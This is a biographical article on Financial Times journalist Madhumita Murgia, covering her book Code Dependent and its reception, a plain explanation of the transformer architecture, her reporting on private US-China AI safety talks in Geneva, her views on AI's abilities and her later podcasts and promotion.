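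Her claim about who suffers has a different weakness. Murgia wrote for the Women's Prize that she realised only while working on the book that she had "unconsciously chosen" people who were marginalised or in a minority, and that AI had made most of their lives harder. This led her to hypothesise that AI may widen inequality. She deserves credit for saying so, but a hypothesis drawn from a dozen chosen cases needs testing on other evidence. If nearly everyone in the book is marginalised, nearly everyone it shows being harmed will be too. The cases show how harm happens, often in convincing detail, but not how common it is or whether better-off people escape it.

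Some outside evidence supports her broader claim. Jansen found that the Top400 drew disproportionately on low-income and migrant neighbourhoods, although the documents had no figures on ethnicity. The Women's Prize reading guide to *Code Dependent* notes that facial recognition makes far more errors with darker-skinned women than with white people. Both findings compare groups, as the broader claim requires, but they cover particular systems and provide little evidence about AI as a whole.

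Murgia rejects the idea that she is a pessimist. She told Hendrix that her scientific training and her years at Wired had inclined her to believe in new technology, and that she was now "much more of a realist". That description is fair, since she thinks AI can do good in medicine and people can fix most of what goes wrong. She also thinks the people who build AI prefer to discuss whether it might one day wipe out humanity, and neglect the harm it is already doing. She wants teachers, doctors and others whose work will change to have a say in how it changes, and she draws hope from cases where people organised, such as the Hollywood strikes and gig workers' unions. However, the book's dozen stories cannot show whether its balance of good and bad is realistic.

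### Reviews and prizes

Will Dean reviewed the book in The Guardian in March 2024, and Pan Macmillan quotes the newspaper calling it "highly readable and deeply important". The Times compared it to *No Logo*, Naomi Klein's attack on corporate brands. Shoshana Zuboff, whose face Harvey had found in Microsoft's dataset, called it the intimate investigation of AI that readers had been waiting for. Publishers choose such lines to sell books, so the full reviews are a better guide to how critics received it.

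Kirkus Reviews gave *Code Dependent* a starred review, praising the clarity and compassion of the writing. It said the focus on insecure workers showed how far rich countries were implicated in harm to poorer ones. Publishers Weekly admired the "vivid, sympathetic reportage" and concluded from it that AI systems merely automate the bad management that workers and citizens already put up with. That reading fits the Amsterdam and Pittsburgh chapters better than the talk of AI changing what it means to be human does.

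Marie Oldfield (2024) wrote the most critical review, for the LSE Review of Books. She found the case studies compelling but complained that Murgia had no clear method, did not justify her choice of subjects and picked research to support strong views. She thought the book's arguments were about workers' and refugees' rights and the global economy, not AI, and that it would have been far more coherent if Murgia had kept to case studies of marginalised groups, or to data transparency. She also objected that the book never defines "algorithm" and describes machine learning incorrectly.

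Oldfield is right about the method, and the Amsterdam chapter's subject supports her complaint that the book stretches the term AI. She also noticed that Murgia is inconsistent about consent, treating the use of people's photographs for facial recognition as an invasion of privacy but accepting the use of their X-rays in medicine without asking whether they agreed. Her other objections are weaker. She took the description of warehouses full of people classifying images as a sign that Murgia did not understand how developers design algorithms, but such labelling is a normal part of building many AI systems. She also asked why being fired by an algorithm is different from being fired by a person. Murgia's answer is that workers can usually find a person and argue with them, though Oldfield could fairly reply that many human employers are no easier to reach.

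The judges of the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction shortlisted *Code Dependent* and five other books in March 2024. ThePrint's *Indian-British writer's book in inaugural Women's Prize for Non-fiction shortlist* (2024) lists the others as books by Laura Cumming, Naomi Klein, Noreen Masud, Tiya Miles and Safiya Sinclair. Suzannah Lipscomb, the historian who chaired the jury, said in Five Books' *Books by Madhumita Murgia* that the book left her never wanting to accept cookies again. Klein won the prize in June for *Doppelganger*.

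Esquire, The Spectator and Publishers Weekly each named *Code Dependent* among the best books of the year, according to the bookseller Readings' page for the book. It has appeared in eight other languages, according to SXSW London's biography of Murgia.

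## Artificial intelligence editor and then news editor, 2023 to 2026

The Financial Times announced Murgia's appointment as artificial intelligence editor in early February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tobitt noted at the time that Google and Microsoft's Bing had presented plans for AI in search within the previous week, and that BuzzFeed planned to use OpenAI's technology to make personalised content. Roula Khalaf, the FT's editor, said AI cut across so many subjects that it required "a singular focus".

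The FT had made AI a reporting beat, but the title of AI editor confused some people in the trade. Esther, writing The Publisher Newsletter that March, had assumed that an AI editor would edit articles produced by AI. According to InPublishing's *Financial Times appoints Madhumita Murgia*, Murgia would be the lead correspondent on the companies, policy and science behind AI and would still report to the technology desk. She would also advise colleagues, especially the technology reporters in San Francisco, and develop coverage with Murad Ahmed, the technology news editor.

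Murgia described the job in late February 2023 in a Nieman Lab interview, *Meet the first-ever artificial intelligence editor at the Financial Times* (Scire, 2023). She called herself an accidental technology journalist. As a biology student she had studied intelligence in a grey parrot named Alex, according to Nieman Lab's introduction. *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor* (Roush, 2023) reprinted her answer that the job was to break news and explain how AI works, how industries will use it and how that affects business and society. She expected AI to spread as cloud computing had, so that correspondents everywhere would run into it. Colleagues covering media and education had already come to her with stories.

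Only weeks after sending off the manuscript of *Code Dependent*, she wanted readers to see AI as "merely a tool that they can wield". This suits an FT reader deciding whether to use a chatbot at work much better than it suits the people in the book, most of whom were subject to systems that somebody else had chosen.

### The eight authors of the transformer paper

In July 2023 Murgia published an account of the eight Google researchers who invented the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals depend on. A year later she told Patel and Murgia's listeners that she had tracked down seven of them to find out how they had come together. The subject was unusual for her, because she thought journalists paid too much attention to the people who make AI.

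The Japan Times (2023) told the same story that month. The researchers discussed over lunch in 2017 how computers could generate text more efficiently. They spent the next five months on experiments, without realising how much they had discovered, and called their paper *Attention Is All You Need*. freeCodeCamp's *The Paper That Created Modern AI* says they aimed to improve Google Translate, which is consistent with this account because a translation program generates text in another language.

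Most language software then used recurrent neural networks. A neural network is machine learning software made of many simple calculations, whose settings change as it learns from examples. A recurrent one processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. By the end of a long paragraph, the summary has often lost information from the beginning. Training is also slow, because each step can't start until the previous one finishes.

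A transformer lets every word draw directly on other words, however far apart they are. In the sentence "The dog ignored the ball because it was tired", the software has to connect "it" with the dog. It first turns each word into a list of numbers, with its position in the sentence included, and from that list calculates three more, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query for "it" with the key for each word, which gives each word a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100 per cent and mixes the words' values in those proportions. The paper writes the whole operation as

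softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of each key, and softmax is the step that converts scores into weights. Suppose that, after the division by √*d*, "dog" scores 3 and "ball" scores 1, and ignore the other words. The weight on "dog" is *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*¹), or about 88 per cent, which leaves 12 per cent for "ball". The new list of numbers for "it" therefore contains mostly information about the dog. Nobody writes these scores by hand. Training adjusts the calculations behind them, and a transformer repeats the operation through many layers.

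The comparisons don't depend on each other, so a chip can do many at once, which let companies train on far more text than before. But doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

To write something, a chatbot uses a transformer to estimate which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Murgia explained this more simply in her Delhi talk, saying that such systems learn patterns from an "obscene amount of data", according to ThePrint. She also said that AI is not self-learning, because people have to teach it, but this is only partly right for chatbots. Most of their training uses ordinary text, in which the next word is already the correct answer, so nobody needs to label it. People do much of their teaching afterwards, when they write and rate sample replies.

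What interested Murgia most about the eight was how different they were. They came from several countries, and Aidan Gomez had been an intern while others were Google veterans. All had left the company by the time she wrote. One was at OpenAI and the rest had founded businesses, including Gomez's Cohere, which builds language models, Noam Shazeer's Character.AI and Jakob Uszkoreit's Inceptive. (Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024, weeks after she listed these on the podcast.)

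Telling the history of generative AI through eight people simplifies it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already used attention for translation in 2014, alongside a recurrent network, and the Google team's major advance was to remove the recurrent network. Still, few papers have been as influential as the Google team's, which had more than 80,000 citations when Murgia's article came out. By 2024, when seven of the eight shared a stage for the first time, the count had passed 100,000, according to NVIDIA, which benefits from transformers because it sells the chips they run on. Its chief executive told the seven that everything people now enjoy in the field goes back to their paper.

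### The Geneva talks

In January 2024, Murgia broke the news that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023 to talk about AI safety. Neither side had made the meetings public. Headlines called the companies American, although Cohere is Canadian.

Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) summarised her report. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had brought the American and Chinese participants together. They discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need to invest more in safety research, and hoped to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. They also worked on policy proposals that contributed to the UN Security Council's meeting on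 AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. More meetings were planned on how to make AI systems follow laws and social norms.

The talks took place while Washington was blocking exports of advanced chips to China. One participant, whom DailyAI quotes from the FT, argued that international safety standards were impossible unless these groups agreed, and that others would follow more easily if they did. But ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which build China's main models, took no part, and Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend. Academics from state-backed institutions may have some influence on Chinese policy, and the government could impose standards on companies, but that is a less direct way to reach agreement than the participant implied.

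Some Chinese scientists were interested enough in the subject to speak about it publicly. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and others had joined Western academics that November in warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted an international regulator, compulsory registration of advanced systems and 30 per cent of research budgets spent on safety.

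Murgia's evidence came from people with direct knowledge of the meetings, including a negotiator who would not be named. The three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in London told the FT that China supported efforts to discuss how to govern AI, a general policy statement that doesn't confirm anything about Geneva. Other outlets repeated her report without adding evidence, and they differ on how far governments were involved. Firstpost says the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the talks, whereas Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says the organisers briefed them beforehand. The second version is safer, and The Asia Business Daily agrees with it.

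Official talks followed on 14 May 2024, also in Geneva. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called them candid and constructive, and traced them to a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November. It gives no reason to think that the private meetings led to the talks. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the talks didn't achieve much. In May 2026 he thought the chances were much better, and urged the two governments to try again. He organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, so he has some stake in the method, but that makes his poor opinion of the 2024 round more persuasive.

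### What she thought AI could do

Murgia also gave her opinions on AI itself in interviews to publicise *Code Dependent*. In May 2024 The Week asked her whether AI would become sentient, meaning able to feel. She did not think so, and was more concerned for now that people treated it as if it were human and told ChatGPT secrets they kept from friends and family. She wondered how this would change their relationships with each other, which is a good question because the answer doesn't depend on whether AI can feel.

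She made a more sweeping claim in Delhi, calling AI "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase from Kate Crawford's 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. She said that AI works with statistics and cannot reason, make decisions or have emotions. But calling software "statistical" describes how it reaches an answer without settling how good the answer can be. Software that reliably predicts the next line of a calculation must in some way be doing the calculation.

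On the podcast with Patel in July 2024, she described AI's work as good enough for a starting point. She had used one of a large AI company's own products to write a briefing for her editor about the company's head, and the result was basic but usable. She said AI would never match the best consultants or journalists, who connect facts and say surprising things, because it lacked human reasoning and creativity. But later in the conversation she allowed that future systems might put pieces of news together as reporters do.

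AI has since become much more capable. By May 2026, according to Singer, models including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. That September, Financial Times reporter Sarah O'Connor discussed on the paper's podcast Czech translators who felt that AI was taking the most creative part of their job. The security findings in particular are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI cannot reason, so Murgia's second, more careful answer now looks more accurate than her first.

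Murgia resisted AI most in journalism, her own trade. She occasionally used it to look for connections between people or to summarise a transcript, but had never thought of having it write a story, and she admitted that this might be arrogance. She expected the media to value human specialists more as AI-generated material spread, and newspapers to stand out because people had checked their facts. Patel suggested the word "premium" for this, and she agreed.

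Readers may well pay more for checked facts, but she gave no evidence that they will, and the FT would benefit if they did. Readers also can't see whether a human has checked a fact, so they have to trust the publisher, a problem she touched on when she said it would become hard to tell real images and video from generated ones. This should help newspapers that people already trust much more than new ones. The FT was also earning money from AI by licensing its journalism to OpenAI, whereas The New York Times had sued the company.

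The closest she came to addressing regulation was in Delhi, where she complained that "there's no gap" between developing AI and releasing it. The American military used the internet long before the public did, which she argued had left time to prepare rules and safeguards. Her own reporting suggests that such a delay helps only if somebody uses it to write rules and then enforces them. Data brokers were selling profiles of her in 2014, and in 2019, a year after Europe's main privacy law took effect, she found health websites sending people's symptoms to advertisers.

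### Following the money

Murgia had long co-hosted "Tech Tonic", the FT's technology podcast. In January 2025, after speaking to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, she went on it to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering emails or ordering groceries. The podcast's notes link to an FT interview in which, according to the headline, Amodei insists that democracies must keep the lead in AI. Anthropic had sent people to Geneva little more than a year before. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can agree on safety rules while they compete, but each side will suspect the other of wanting rules that slow it down.

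The following month she presented a series called "Making money from AI". She had been considering the question since the previous summer, when Goldman Sachs questioned in a report whether generative AI cost too much for too little benefit. She told Patel at the time that hardware suppliers such as Nvidia were clearly making money and that OpenAI's revenue was rising, but that OpenAI's customers might stop paying if they saw no effect on their profits within a year or two. She thought customer service was the most promising use. She recalled that Klarna, a payments company, had reported an improvement of 20 or 30 per cent in resolving complaints, though she wasn't sure of the number, which came from Klarna itself.

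For the series she went back to Goldman Sachs and had two of its senior people, Jim Covello and George Lee, debate the case for investing. She also interviewed the heads of Synthesia and Replit, which sell AI tools for making video and writing code, and a manager at the energy supplier Octopus. Including Octopus, which buys AI, was sensible because sellers' sales can grow while their customers are still experimenting. The next episode was about what the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had built a powerful model with less money, meant for the enormous valuations of its American competitors.

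The debate over whether the AI boom was a bubble continued in September 2026, when "Tech Tonic" covered it again. By then, AI-related investments were worth up to half the value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. In an episode on 13 May 2026, Murgia and Stephen Morris, the FT's San Francisco bureau chief, discussed whether Google DeepMind could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both built their businesses on the transformer, a Google invention. At the FT's weekend festival that September, she talked to the philosopher Alain de Botton about whether AI could help people understand themselves and each other, according to the Financial Times. She had asked a less hopeful version of this question in 2024, about people confiding in chatbots.

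### A prize and a promotion

After several shortlistings, Murgia won Science and Technology Journalist of the Year at the News Media Association's Press Awards in London on 18 April 2024. InPublishing's *Press Awards 2024* (2024) lists the winners. Pew Literary says she won for her stories on generative AI and its effect on business, which were part of her new beat. Her book about older kinds of AI was shortlisted for the Women's Prize the same spring.

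In January 2025 the FT hired Melissa Heikkilä from MIT Technology Review as AI correspondent, a separate role from Murgia's, as Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent* reported.

On 17 November 2026 Roush reported Murgia's promotion to tech and AI news editor. As AI editor she had been the paper's lead writer on AI and had advised colleagues whose stories touched on it, while Ahmed, as technology news editor, developed the coverage with her. Murgia now oversees the FT's technology and AI news worldwide, so she is responsible for other reporters' stories as well as her own.
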